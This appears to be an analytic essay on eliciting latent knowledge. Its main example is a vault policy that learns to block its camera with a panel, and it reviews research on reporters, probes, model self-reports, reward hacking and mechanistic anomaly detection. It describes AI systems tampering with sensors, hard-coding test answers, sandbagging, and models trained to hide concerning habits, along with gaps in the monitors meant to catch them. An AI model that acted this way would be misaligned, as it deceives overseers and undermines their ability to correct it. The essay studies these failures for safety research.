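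*The fact matters for the loss.* For an agent that learns from reward, this means the best action depends on the fact. The presence of a thief matters because the best action is to swing the panel if a thief is there and to leave it alone otherwise. The condition of the picture also matters, since swinging a painted-over panel at a thief is worse than doing nothing. The diamond's fate does not matter, because once the panel covers the lens, the policy gets the same reward whether the thief pockets the diamond or drops it.

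The gripper's reward depended on how the scene looked to the evaluators. A gripper in front of an object could get as much reward as one holding it, until OpenAI added white lines that helped the evaluators tell the two apart. After that, whether the gripper held the object affected its reward. So what training rewards an agent for tracking depends partly on what its overseers can see.

*Some feature of the computation tracks the fact, and the system does better as a result.* This criterion carries over most easily to present facts. Something in the vault policy must respond to thieves, and something in the gripper's policy presumably responded to the gripper's position relative to the object. But the picture was intact throughout training, so training could not have produced a feature that varies with the picture's condition. A policy could get a perfect training score by treating the picture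 as permanent.

This criterion also has a loophole when a system acts. The state that triggers the panel correlates with the coming footage because it causes that footage, and the policy earns its reward that way. Read literally, the criterion therefore supports saying that the policy knows what the footage will show, even if it has only a reflex. The problem doesn't arise in this form for a predictor, because predicting the footage for a given plan doesn't cause that footage. For a policy, the criterion should require a feature that varies with the panel's effect even when the command to swing stays the same.

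*On this particular occasion, the system does better than it would have if the other answer were right, because of that same feature.* This criterion works well for a predictor, whose forecast of tampered footage would be wrong if nobody had tampered. It works badly for a policy, because swinging the panel earns 0.9 whether or not a thief is present, so the comparison gives no sign that the policy knew about the thief. Comparing actions could repair the criterion. Swinging the panel beats leaving it alone by 0.9 when a thief is there and loses by 0.1 when nobody is, so the thief's presence passes. The condition of the picture fails because, although it greatly affects the reward, no feature of the policy is responsible for getting it right. The diamond's fate fails because it doesn't affect the reward.

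So the criteria give fairly good reason to think the policy knows there is a thief at the pedestal, if we set aside the requirement about language. They give little reason to think it knows what swinging the panel will do, and even less to think it knows about the diamond.

### Why the argument from footage lapses

ARC's argument that a predictor must know about tampering lapses for a policy, which never has to get any footage right. To state the difference more exactly, let h and h′ be two histories of observations and actions. A perfect predictor has to distinguish them if some action a would lead to different observations, that is, if

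P(o | h, a) ≠ P(o | h′, a)

for some possible observation o. A policy has to distinguish them only if no single action is best in both.

In ARC's example of the diamond and the photograph clipped to the lens, a predictor must use any hint about which vault it is in, but a policy can ignore the hint if the best action in both vaults is to keep still.

A policy may have to track present facts that are closely connected to tampering. Suppose someone sometimes moves the camera out of the panel's reach. When a thief appears, the best action is to swing the panel if it can reach the camera and to lock the doors otherwise. A successful policy has to respond to where the camera is, and a reporter might be able to translate the relevant state as "the camera is within reach". An overseer who knew how the panel worked could guess from this that the lens was about to be blocked, but the policy itself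 may never make that inference.

Adding more situations doesn't by itself force a policy to forecast. A policy's actions depend only on what it has observed so far. If a future event matters for its choice, those observations must contain some sign of the event, and the policy only needs to react correctly to that sign. A forecast may still be the most compact way for a network of limited size to handle many such signs, but the network doesn't have to use one.

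### Whether the definition can wait

Christiano and colleagues expected arguments about what a model "really knows" and decided to put them off. Every approach to ELK they had considered failed in some case where they could recognize knowledge without defining it. They wrote that the field will have made significant progress by the time approaches fail only in debatable cases. Until then, they rely on human judgment as the final test.

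Researchers who test training strategies by looking for counterexamples can reject a strategy with one conceivable case in which it clearly goes wrong, and they can choose that case. They often choose a predictor that reasons with a Bayes net, because it is then obvious what the predictor knows. People who want to use a finished strategy on a real robot have to work with the robot's network as it is, whether or not it is obvious what the network knows.

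Some action-only agents are still clear cases. If a network has formed a forecast of the coming footage and uses it to choose actions, few people would deny that it has knowledge to elicit. At the other extreme, a reflex to swing a panel clearly seems to involve no knowledge of where the diamond will end up. The ambiguous cases are in between, where an agent behaves across many situations as if it knew what its actions would do, but nobody can identify a state that represents those effects.

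ARC's standard for success forbids only answers that the system *unambiguously* knows to be worse, so a misleading answer doesn't count as a failure when it is debatable whether the policy knows better. This is harmless while researchers are looking for clear counterexamples. But an overseer who relied on the same standard for an action-only agent could be falsely reassured by a reporter that met it.

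Paul Christiano suggested another way to deal with disputed beliefs in an earlier post, *Towards formalizing universality*. The post considers several procedures for ascribing beliefs to an arbitrary computation. In one of them, we assume that the computation is trying to achieve something and ascribe to it the beliefs that would make sense of what it does. If we assume that the vault policy is trying to get good footage, this procedure ascribes to it the belief that the panel still has its picture, even after someone has painted over it.

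Another procedure is to check how the behaviour depends on the facts. In the post's example, a program outputs 1 when given 113327 and "would have" output 0 if that number weren't prime, so we might say that it knows the number is prime. By this test, the vault policy knows about the thief, because it wouldn't have swung the panel if the room had been empty, but it knows nothing about the picture, because it would swing the panel at a thief whether or not the picture was intact.

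*Towards formalizing universality* denies that there must be a unique answer even to what a human "really" believes, and it doesn't try to pick the right procedure. Instead, it proposes that a question-answering system should be better informed than any beliefs that a reasonable procedure ascribes to the computation. A procedure is reasonable if it doesn't do the "hard work" itself. An engineer with a wiring diagram could start from the command "swing" and work out what the judges will see, but this procedure wouldn't be reasonable because most of that knowledge would come from the engineer.

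Under this standard, overseers of the vault would not have to decide what the policy really knows. The reporter would have to reflect every reasonable ascription of beliefs to the policy, including the belief that the panel hides the pedestal. But the post says it has no precise account of which procedures for ascribing beliefs are reasonable, and much of the sceptic's dispute is about whether a procedure finds a belief or supplies it.

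### Honesty in a causal model

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives ELK the formal definition that ARC left for later. It uses causal influence diagrams, networks of variables joined by arrows that show which variables affect which. The variables represent the environment, the agent's decisions and the utility it receives. An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the agent sees that variable before deciding. All other variables are latent for the agent at that point.

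In one example, an AI reads reports of temperature, rainfall and wind, and has to say whether the sun was shining. The developers see the same reports but not the sunshine, so their feedback can't depend directly on it, and there is no arrow from the sunshine to the utility.

Friedl and colleagues distinguish the true model of the environment, M*, from the agent's subjective model, Mᴬ. An answer is truthful if it is correct. An answer y to a question about a variable Y is honest if no other value is more probable according to the agent:

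Pr_Mᴬ(Y = y | what the agent sees) ≥ Pr_Mᴬ(Y = ŷ | what the agent sees), for every possible value ŷ

For instance, if a football referee ignores the linesmen's accurate report because he wrongly believes they have taken bribes, and calls a player offside, the call is honest but not truthful.

For an agent with a subjective model, this definition makes the elicitation question quite definite. An overseer could look up the most probable value and compare it with the reporter's answer. But the definition assumes that the agent has a subjective model and that this model has the same variables as the real environment, so the agent always assigns some probability to the diamond's fate. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty when they ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in one's world model. The diamond's fate may be such a variable for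 the vault policy.

They have some grounds for assuming a model. They define an agent as a policy oracle, a map that gives a policy for every possible change in the environment, and call it robustly capable if that policy is always the best one. By Richens and Everitt's theorem, an agent that comes close to this must have a nearly correct causal model. The vault policy's response to the painted-over panel shows that it doesn't come close. The theorem also requires that the agent's decision affect nothing in the environment except its utility. That is reasonable for answers about the weather, which don't change the weather, but swinging a panel earns reward by changing the footage.

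Their main result, the impossibility theorem, doesn't need that last condition. Suppose an evaluator rewards answers that match its own best guess, and it makes no mistakes in training but would make some in another situation. Suppose also that the training method is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable in the training situations. Then the method may produce an "evaluation simulator" instead of an honest agent. An evaluation simulator gives the answers the evaluator would believe.

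The evaluation simulator is a more general form of ARC's human simulator, and training fails to rule it out for the same reason. For example, if an engineer correctly labels every program in the training set, an AI could learn either to say whether code works or to say what the engineer would think. The answers would differ only when code has a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice. A training method that selects only on behaviour in training therefore can't favour one over the other.

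The theorem shows that such training can't guarantee an honest agent, though it may still produce one. The theorem also doesn't rule out methods that favour some capable agents over others, perhaps by examining how they work inside. A separate theorem, which assumes that decisions affect only the utility, shows that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent will be an evaluation simulator.

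Despite the paper's title, none of this supports the sceptic. The impossibility theorem is about how hard it is to get an agent to report its beliefs, not about whether it has any. The most promising way round the theorem is for developers to examine the agent's internals to favour an honest reporter. But if the agent has no forecast, as the sceptic suggests, they will find none to check the reporter's answers against.

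### Four agents

How definite the answer is depends on the agent. Suppose an overseer asks four agents what swinging the panel will do to the footage. None of them has a component that engineers trained to predict.

The first agent has nevertheless formed a correct forecast of the footage and uses it to choose actions. Another agent succeeds at so many goals that an observer can recover the panel's effects from its choices. It has no distinct state for those effects, but retraining it on one goal also changes its choices for related goals. The single-goal agent is the vault policy, which has only its tendencies. A lookup table makes the same choices as the agent with many goals, but has a separate row for each combination of goal and situation.

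None of these philosophers or researchers discusses these exact agents, so the entries below give what each view implies about them. In these entries, a correct belief counts as knowledge.

| Agent | Representationalism | Schwitzgebel | Dennett | Criteria of Christiano and colleagues | Friedl and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden forecast used in acting | It knows | Close to knowing | It knows | Strong evidence that it knows, except on language | Honest answer is the value its forecast makes most probable |
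| Model recoverable only from choices | It does not know | In between | It knows | Open to dispute | Definite if the recovered model counts as the agent's own |
| Single-goal tendencies | It does not know | Close to not knowing | It does not know, or no fact if rival interpretations tie | Little evidence that it knows | Undefined, for lack of a subjective model |
| Lookup table | It does not know | In between, but nearer to not knowing | It knows, if this interpretation predicts it best | Little evidence that it knows | Same as for the agent with many goals |

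The views differ little on the hidden forecast, and most lean the same way on the single-goal policy. They differ most on the agents whose choices reveal a model that no internal state represents. More experiments on those agents wouldn't settle this disagreement, because it is about what the word "know" requires. Overseers can still find out everything of practical interest about these agents, such as which bets they make and how retraining changes those bets.

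For the single-goal policy, "it does not know" is probably the best answer, and a useful one for an overseer, who then has to find out about the diamond in some other way. But a reporter can give this answer only if its designers allow for it. Friedl and colleagues require the agent to name a value, so an agent that considers theft and safety equally likely can honestly answer either "stolen" or "safe". A reporter trained only on examples labelled "yes" or "no" will probably still give one of those answers when the policy has no information about the diamond.

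## Turning know-how into statements

If a reporter correctly answers a question about the diamond, it may have translated information already in the SmartVault policy, or it may have computed the answer itself from the camera footage. In the second case, the overseers have accidentally built a predictor, and its answers don't explain why the policy acts as it does.

### The planets and the law of gravity

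In 2020, the year before ARC's report, Paul Christiano wrote about "inaccessible information", meaning things a model may have learned that people can't easily train it to output because they can't check the answers. For example, what a person is thinking is inaccessible, but what they will say is accessible because anyone can compare the prediction with what they say.

Alex Flint's *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* illustrates this with a world that has machine learning but not Newton's mechanics. People there train a network on a few hundred days of planetary positions, and it predicts them accurately many days ahead. Flint presumes that the network has in some sense discovered Newtonian mechanics, because that is the most compact way to make such predictions. People could also train it to describe the laws in words. But since nobody knows the laws, they could only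 reward descriptions for being short and plausible, and might end up with a network that gives whatever explanation sounds best. Christiano called this behavior the instrumental policy, and it resembles ARC's human simulator.

Flint concluded that people have to look inside a model to tell whether it is honest, and wanted engineers to rely more on design and less on searching for networks that score well. Christiano agreed that design had succeeded in other fields, but replied that search was far outperforming it in AI.

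A commenter questioned the presumption that a network that predicts the planets' positions has learned Newton's law of gravity. Astronomers had models that predicted the positions of stars long before Newton, and similar models might work for planets. If the network works like one of those, a reporter that states the law of gravity correctly describes how the planets move but not how the network predicts them. The presumption is weaker still for a policy, which doesn't have to predict anything.

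### Learning the vault from the labels

Suppose engineers record the vault policy's activity each time it acts, and label each recording by whether the footage then showed a diamond. Anyone can supply these labels by watching the footage. Let x be what the policy observes, g = h(x) its internal activity and π(x) its command. Leaving chance and hidden facts aside, let F(x, a) be what the camera shows after action a. If g preserves enough detail to recover x, the reporter can learn the function

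r(g) = F(h⁻¹(g), π(h⁻¹(g)))

This always gives the right answer. The reporter learns F, the way the vault responds, from the labels. It only needs the policy to supply a usable record of the scene, so the policy could be a lookup table or a reflex.

If the network has no memory and no randomness, g can't carry more information about the outcome than x does, because the network computes g from x. A policy can contribute only computation it has already done on x, or facts about the vault that training left in its weights. So whether a report reveals knowledge depends on which component did the computation.

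A reporter that worked out the answers itself, without drawing on the policy's knowledge, would be useful for ordinary break-ins. But if someone painted over the picture on the panel, the reporter would go on predicting a diamond, because all its labels were collected before the change. An overseer could easily mistake that prediction for a false belief of the policy's.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) shows this kind of error in language models. Li and colleagues studied methods in which one model, the reporter, receives another model's internal activity and describes it in words. They invented people with particular tastes in food, music and games, and trained a model on their biographies. A reporter that hadn't been trained on the biographies recovered none of these facts from the model's activity. They then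 trained the reporter on the biographies instead of the other model. A faithful reporter should have scored zero, but between 12% and 50% of its answers were right, depending on the fact and the method. Some of these may have been lucky, since one method is scored as correct if any of its many outputs contains the answer. Li and colleagues still conclude that the reporter's answers came from its own training. Their models had only about 8 billion parameters, and larger ones might behave differently.

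### Controls and their gaps

One control is a second reporter that gets the same labels but only the raw inputs. If it does equally well, the first reporter may not have needed the policy's activity. Li and colleagues tried this on questions, such as naming a country's currency, that earlier researchers had used to show that their reporters worked. Given only the text, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 64%, the same as a trained reporter that read the model's activity. Ministral 8B averaged 68% from the text and 61% from the activity.

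When Molinari and colleagues made this comparison on OpenVLA, the probes on the policy's activity did better than the control at every horizon, from one step ahead to 30. Since that activity also contains the coming action, a fairer control would get the command for that action along with the images. Even if the two then did equally well, the policy might still contain a forecast, because it and the control reporter could each have computed the same one.

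Another control replaces the policy with an untrained network of the same shape, with random weights. Probes can still extract quite a lot of information from such a network. *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (Anand, Racah and colleagues, 2019) trained linear probes to read facts such as the player's position and the game score in 22 video games. Always guessing the most common value gave an average F1 score of 0.14. Probes on an untrained network scored 0.44, more than half of the 0.82 achieved by training the whole network on the labels.

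*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-scanning study in which standard analyses found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. It warns that probes, and even causal methods, can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks. One likely reason, which *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) discusses, is that a random network largely preserves the structure of its inputs. A reporter attached to an untrained vault policy can therefore still extract information about the room, if less accurately. If the reporter answers better from the trained policy's activity, training has helped, but perhaps only by making thieves easier to locate, which the policy must do in order to act.

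*Emergence of Abstract State Representations in Embodied Sequence Modeling* (2023) uses a cruder baseline, which always predicts that nothing has changed since the start. In the vault, a reporter that always reported the diamond on the pedestal would be right on most nights, so a reporter's accuracy matters only on nights when the diamond is not there.

Engineers can also try to make the reporter too small to learn the vault's dynamics. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a way to check whether a probe is small enough. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech from a language model's activity, then gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained the probes again. The random labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising them.

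| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random parts of speech |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% |

The large probe could have learned nearly anything, so its score on the real task is weak evidence about the language model. Its score on random labels also depends on the model, however. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that this score fell substantially when the model was untrained. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) avoids having to tune the probe's size by measuring how briefly the labels can be described given the model's activity.

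In the vault, no limit on the reporter's size is strict enough, because a single weight can link the state that triggers the panel to the right answer about the footage. If a small reporter fails, that is only weak evidence that the information is missing, as *Excess Separability* (2026) notes for linear probes.

I think withholding labels is a better control than any of these.

Engineers could train the reporter on questions about the doors and lights, never mention the panel, and then ask about it. A correct answer couldn't come from labels about the panel, but it could come from general knowledge of what panels do if the reporter is a language model. To rule that out, engineers could train two policies in vaults that look identical to the cameras, except that one panel carries a picture and the other is blank. If the reporter gives different answers for the two policies when both receive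 the same images, the difference must come from the policies. But the reporter might only be detecting that one policy never swings its panel and inferring the reason.

### Language models that describe their habits

Language models can put some of their own tendencies into words without a separate reporter. Jan Betley and colleagues reported this in *Language Models Can Articulate Their Implicit Goals* (later retitled *Tell Me About Yourself*, 2025). They fine-tuned models on examples that showed a behaviour, such as choosing risky options, but never described it. Afterwards, with none of the examples in the prompt, a model could describe itself with a sentence like "I take risky options". Models could also learn different habits for different simulated people and report each one correctly.

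Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest change that produces this effect in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*. They trained one model to take gambles, another to write insecure code, and others to steer a user into saying a secret word. Then they asked questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" Even when they trained only a tiny addition to a single layer, they classified 100% of the answers about risk as self-aware, 85% of those about code, and 66% and 56% for the two secret words. Adding one fixed vector to the network's activity worked about as well. The vectors for risk and code were nearly unrelated, which is evidence against the models having a general ability to inspect their own habits.

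A fixed push towards risk might affect a model's choice between two lotteries in much the same way as its choice between the words "risk" and "safety". The model would then describe itself correctly without using any information about its choices. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) gives a similar explanation for a simpler case. After ordinary training to produce certain words in response to prompts, Qwen3-8B could also answer questions about what its first or second word would be, apparently because it had learned to answer a question about a prompt by giving its answer to the prompt itself.

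The results of Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, are harder to explain away. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the choices of 100 imaginary characters, each of whom had random preferences and made one type of decision. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats that differed in five ways, such as ceiling height, and each feature had a random weight between −100 and 100. The training data included 50 choices per character but never the weights. The models' reports of how heavily they weighed each feature correlated with the weights behind their actual choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, compared with 0.10 and −0.01 for the untrained versions. Training on correct reports for half of the characters raised the correlation for the other half to about 0.75. Plunkett and colleagues remain agnostic about whether the models introspect.

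In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained something closer to ARC's reporter. They gave known habits to hundreds of copies of a language model, then trained a single add-on that makes each copy describe its own. They tested it on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have concerning habits and were trained not to confess them. The add-on described the habit correctly at least some of the time for 50 of the 56. An automated investigator identified the habit 59% of the time with the add-on, against 53% with the next best tool. The add-on had no labels for these models, so much of the detail presumably came from the models themselves. It also sometimes reports habits that models don't have. It reported deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of answers from two models that underperform on purpose, but also in 15.8% of answers from comparable models that don't.

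Ordinary self-reports are much less reliable. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested twelve models and model settings on nine evaluations of behaviour such as giving in to a user who wrongly disputes a correct answer. They asked each model how often it would behave in these ways in various situations. Its predictions correlated with its actual behaviour at only 0.04, or 0.24 if it saw the exact test questions. Asking about "capable AI agents in general" instead gave a correlation of 0.28, and averaging other models' predictions about themselves gave 0.35. Asking about "you" mainly made the answers more flattering. Frontier models were no better at predicting their own behaviour.

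This seems to conflict with *Looking Inward* (2024), in which models trained to predict their own behaviour outperformed other models trained on the same data. But a model can predict its response to one prompt by computing the response and then describing it, while no single run of the network contains a rate across many situations. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that training on such rates can only install a "declarative lookup", a stored answer that the model didn't have before. In their experiments, the training also changed the behaviour, so the new answers partly described how the model behaved before it.

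Even a perfect description of a tendency would not be a forecast. A model could accurately report that it takes risky options without predicting how much money it will lose. Shenoy and colleagues also tested a model that had learned dozens of habits for exploiting the biases of a reward model, the network that scores its answers. The model reported 16 of 52 habits with the add-on and two without the add-on. It never reported that the habits all served to raise its score.

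### Shoppers and children

People also explain their behaviour with general theories. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it, nearly all denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson also found that outsiders who only heard a situation described often named the same causes as the people who had been in it. They concluded that both groups drew on shared ideas about what influences people. Blandfort and Pawar's question about AI agents in general is a similar control to asking these outsiders.

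The developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith studied how children come to know explicitly what they can already do. She and Bärbel Inhelder asked children to balance blocks on a narrow bar. Some blocks had a hidden weight at one end. Four- and five-year-olds balanced both kinds by feel. Six- and seven-year-olds placed every block at its midpoint, and when the weighted blocks fell, the children often declared them impossible to balance. By eight or nine, children could balance both kinds again.

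Karmiloff-Smith proposed that the mind redescribes a skill in a new format, which other parts of the mind can use and people can eventually put into words. The middle group had formed a theory that things balance in the middle. The theory came from their experience with blocks but left out what they had been responding to by feel. If a reporter redescribes a policy's skill similarly, its statements may be simpler than the skill and wrong where the skill works best.

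### Forecasts from text, tendencies from reward

A language-model agent may get its forecasts and its tendencies from different stages of training. It can learn from text that a program with hard-coded answers to its tests will fail on other inputs. Training on reward may then give it a habit of hard-coding the answers, because programs that pass the tests earn reward. An overseer who asks what hard-coding would lead to could get an honest and accurate forecast that has no influence on what the agent does.

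Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, test for such gaps by asking a model for the probability that a patient has a disease and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. If the stated probability is the belief behind the decision, two conditions should hold.

The model's decision should add no information about the patient beyond its stated probability. Suppose a model gives each of 200 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, but diagnoses it in 50 of them. If 30 of those 50 have the disease and only 30 of the other 150 do, the model's choices reflect information missing from its stated probability. As the stated probability rises, the model's choices should also shift towards actions that make more sense if the disease is present. The researchers don't need to know how the model values each outcome, because they check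 whether any fixed set of values would fit its choices.

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children. The models could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. To measure how much information these decisions added to the models' stated probabilities, the researchers predicted the true diagnosis from the stated probability, then added the decision and measured how far the error fell. The decisions added information in all 16 combinations of model and task.

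| Model | Average fall in error | Tasks with a clear shift in choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 2 of 4 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | 3 of 4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 2 of 4 |

For the stronger models the gap is fairly small, so their stated probabilities are a reasonable, though incomplete, guide to their choices. In six of the other seven cases, the choices were still compatible with a weak shift in the right direction. The exception was Llama's choices about fever.

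Yamin and colleagues prove that if both conditions hold, the model's choices are indistinguishable from those of some roughly rational agent that really holds the stated belief. They add that this result is closer to failing to refute the model's report than to confirming it, and that a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could meet both conditions.

The test also concerns a fact that the model's decision doesn't change, namely whether a patient has heart disease. To test forecasts about consequences, researchers would have to ask how likely an outcome is after each possible action. They could then check only the answer about the action the agent took, unless they could rerun the same situation with a different action.

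## Harm from an agent that predicts nothing

An honest reporter can only pass on what an agent knows. Suppose the SmartVault policy swings its panel only because doing so earned reward in training, and nothing in the network represents what happens to the diamond. If an overseer asks whether the diamond is safe, the reporter answers that the policy doesn't know. This answer is honest and meets ARC's standard for ELK, but it doesn't stop a thief from taking the diamond.

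The answer would come up every night, including nights when the policy locks the doors and keeps the thief out. If the overseer tried to stop the policy whenever the answer came up, they would soon have to ignore the answer or switch the policy off altogether.

Christiano and colleagues were worried about AI systems that make important decisions without telling anyone basic facts they understand about the consequences. A policy that makes such decisions without understanding the consequences poses a different problem, which solving ELK for that policy wouldn't fix.

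### Tampering without foresight

The simulated gripper that blocked the camera shows that an agent can learn unwanted behavior while knowing very little. The agent could learn to block the camera simply because some attempts happened to put the gripper in the line of sight and the evaluators preferred those clips. Neyman (2023) used this example in *Heuristic Arguments*, a talk about ARC's work, to illustrate reward misspecification, which means rewarding an AI for actions that look good but aren't what you want.

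ARC's report points out that tampering leaves everything looking normal only if someone has put in extra work. A video placed in front of a camera could show almost anything, so if it shows people going about their ordinary business, someone must have made or chosen it with care. But training can produce a convincing fake by selection, without foresight, as it did with the panel. The finished policy needs no record of why its actions were selected.

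### Whether elaborate tampering requires a model

One reassuring reply is that the most worrying kind of tampering, unlike covering a lens by reflex, would take many steps and have to work the first time in an unfamiliar building. An agent capable of that would have to be good at achieving many different goals, and an observer could then recover a transition model from its choices. Richens and colleagues similarly argue that the recovered model gets more accurate as the agent gets better at long tasks, where they expect reward hacking, or earning reward in unintended ways, to matter most. If this is right, an agent with no recoverable model would be too limited to do anything very elaborate.

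This is a good argument about agents that succeed in new situations without practice. Richens and colleagues note that an agent that had to achieve their either-or goals on its first attempt, perhaps because a failure would kill it, would need to meet the theorem's standard of competence. Choosing at random doesn't remove the need for a model either. Cifuentes compares random agents to randomised tests for prime numbers, which use simpler mathematics than deterministic tests but still need some. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano mentions a model that tries to hack into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, to get reward. An agent probably couldn't do this without anticipating what at least some of its commands would do.

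The length of a plan is a poor measure of the foresight behind it when the agent has been able to practise. Suppose a way of tampering takes 12 steps and the agent can choose from five actions at each step. If reward comes only at the end, an agent that acts at random will need 5¹², or about 244 million, episodes on average to find the right sequence. But if every correct step earns a little reward, and the agent keeps each one it finds, it needs about five tries per step, or 60 in total. Judges who score footage by how good it looks may well give partial credit like this.

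A narrow agent can also do a lot of damage, because the harm a policy can do depends on what it controls. A policy that runs the valves of a single chemical plant could cause a disaster through one learned behaviour. The theorem requires success at many goals, so it doesn't imply that anyone could recover a model from such a policy.

Even for a very general agent, the guarantee is weak for rare events. If a transition has a probability of 0.001 and a perfect agent handles all goals up to depth 101, the bound on the error is about 0.0045, so the estimate could be anywhere from 0 to 0.0055. The agent would have to handle goals up to a depth of about 2,000 before the guaranteed error was no larger than the probability itself. Events this rare can still matter, since a vault that loses its diamond on one night in a thousand loses it about once every three years.

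### A separately trained predictor

If the policy doesn't forecast the results of its actions, engineers can train another network to do so. They record each action and what the cameras and sensors show afterward, then train a predictor on the recordings. When the policy proposes a command, the predictor forecasts the result. To look further ahead, the engineers give the predicted images to the policy, take its next command, and repeat. People can then block a command if they dislike the predicted results.

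The recordings have to include actions that the policy wouldn't normally take. If the policy always swings the panel when a thief reaches the pedestal, no recording shows what happens when a thief is there and the panel stays still. The engineers would have to override the policy sometimes, which may be expensive or dangerous outside a simulation.

The predictor also has to be accurate in situations the policy can handle but people can't. Richens and colleagues cite several proposals that use a predictive model to check whether plans are safe, and others that build a predictor instead of an agent. They see a major obstacle to all of these proposals because the abilities of model-free agents will probably outpace our ability to learn accurate models of complex environments.

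If the predictor is accurate, the overseers face the original ELK problem. They need a reporter for the predictor to find out whether the diamond in the forecast footage is real, and training might produce a human simulator instead. They are still better off than before, because ARC's argument about accurate footage now applies. The predictor must have information about the tampering, while the policy might have had none.

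A reliable reporter could also improve the policy. Christiano and colleagues mention that a solution to ELK could help provide a reward for model-free training. Engineers could retrain the vault policy using the reporter's answers about the diamond instead of the judges' opinions of the footage. Swinging the panel would then stop earning reward, and nobody would need to know whether the policy had understood what it was doing. But the new training would also favour any action that made the reporter wrongly answer "safe", so the reporter would have to be right even about actions the policy hadn't tried before.

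Engineers have made much more progress with predictors than with reporters. Robot models such as GR00T 2 already predict the results of their actions. For reporters, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) argued that existing models didn't pose hard cases of ELK, and suggested some toy worlds to practise on. In one, a robot pushes rocks and a diamond around a grid. Two cameras record the colour of what's in front of them, and a pressure plate under the diamond measures its weight. After 200 steps, a robber starts trying to push the diamond off the grid. A network learns to predict the sensor readings, and the researchers have to tell whether it predicts normal readings because the diamond stayed in place or because other objects of the same colour and weight replaced it. ARC expected ordinary training on labelled examples to work in these worlds, so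 success there would be weak evidence about cases that people can't label.

### A transition model extracted from the agent

Richens and colleagues propose getting the forecast from the agent itself. An overseer would recover a transition model from the agent's either-or choices, then use it to simulate the agent's plans and look for harmful outcomes. Unlike a trained predictor, the extracted model doesn't need a reporter, because it is a table of probabilities for states that people have named. If "the diamond is gone" is one of those states, the overseer can look up its probability.

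This procedure doesn't work on the vault policy, because the policy doesn't accept goals. It would keep swinging the panel at thieves whichever bet the overseer offered. For an agent that does accept goals, the overseer also has to be confident that the agent can pursue them competently, and the states have to include whatever might go wrong.

So far, researchers have tested extraction in small simulated environments, on agents that plan with an explicit model. A more informative test would use existing agents that can follow new goals without further training, when those goals are written in temporal logic, the formal language used in the theorem. Richens and colleagues suggest extracting world models from these agents to debug their behaviour.

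The number of questions needed is a serious problem. A vault with 20 on-off sensors has just over a million possible states. With five actions, there are about 5.5 trillion possible transitions, and estimating each one would take several questions. Most of these transitions never happen, but the overseer would need to know which ones to skip. Richens and colleagues leave developing scalable methods to future work.

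An extracted model can also leave out causes that matter for safety. Suppose the weight on the pedestal and the reading on a display always change in the same step. Richens and colleagues show that which of two such variables affects the other generally can't be determined from the transition probabilities. An engineer therefore can't use the table to find out whether the display will still work after someone rewires it.

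The main objection is that extraction, like the reassuring argument, requires the agent to be generally competent, so it is almost useless to an overseer when a narrow policy has learned one harmful habit.

### Checking for the usual reasons

ARC's later approach to ELK, mechanistic anomaly detection, aims to flag an output that a network produces for unusual internal reasons, even if the output looks ordinary. Researchers collect cases in which the diamond appears safe and almost always is. They then look for an explanation of how the network's weights produce this result, and check whether the same explanation covers each new case.

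The explanation may combine many reasons, and nobody needs to label each one good or bad. The researchers choose a small number ε that is larger than the share of cases in which tampering could have occurred. Any set of reasons that explains at least 1 − ε of the cases might be the complete set of good reasons, so they treat a new case as suspect if even one such set fails to explain it.

For example, suppose the diamond appeared safe on 10,000 nights, for these reasons:

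| Reason the diamond appeared safe | Nights |
|---|---|
| Nobody came | 9,000 |
| Locked doors stopped a thief | 990 |
| Turning off the lights stopped a thief | 5 |
| The panel hid a theft | 5 |

With ε = 0.001, a set of reasons can leave up to ten nights unexplained. One such set omits the panel, so the method flags any new night on which the panel is the reason. It never flags the locked doors, because every set that omits them leaves too many nights unexplained. It also flags turning off the lights, even though that was an honest defence.

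ARC considers this the more serious problem. A method that is good at detecting unusual reasons may flag a clever new defence as readily as tampering. One possible remedy is to use two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate. If a defence works, both readings look right for the same reason, which is that the diamond is still there, whereas tampering affects the two readings by separate routes. ARC mostly set this idea aside until it had a better account of what an explanation is.

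The vault policy poses a further problem because tampering is normal for that policy. If the panel had hidden a theft on 1,000 of the 10,000 nights, a set of reasons that left out the panel would cover only 90% of the nights, and the method would accept the panel as a usual reason. The researchers need a collection of nights with almost no tampering, and they may have to check the pedestal in person to get one.

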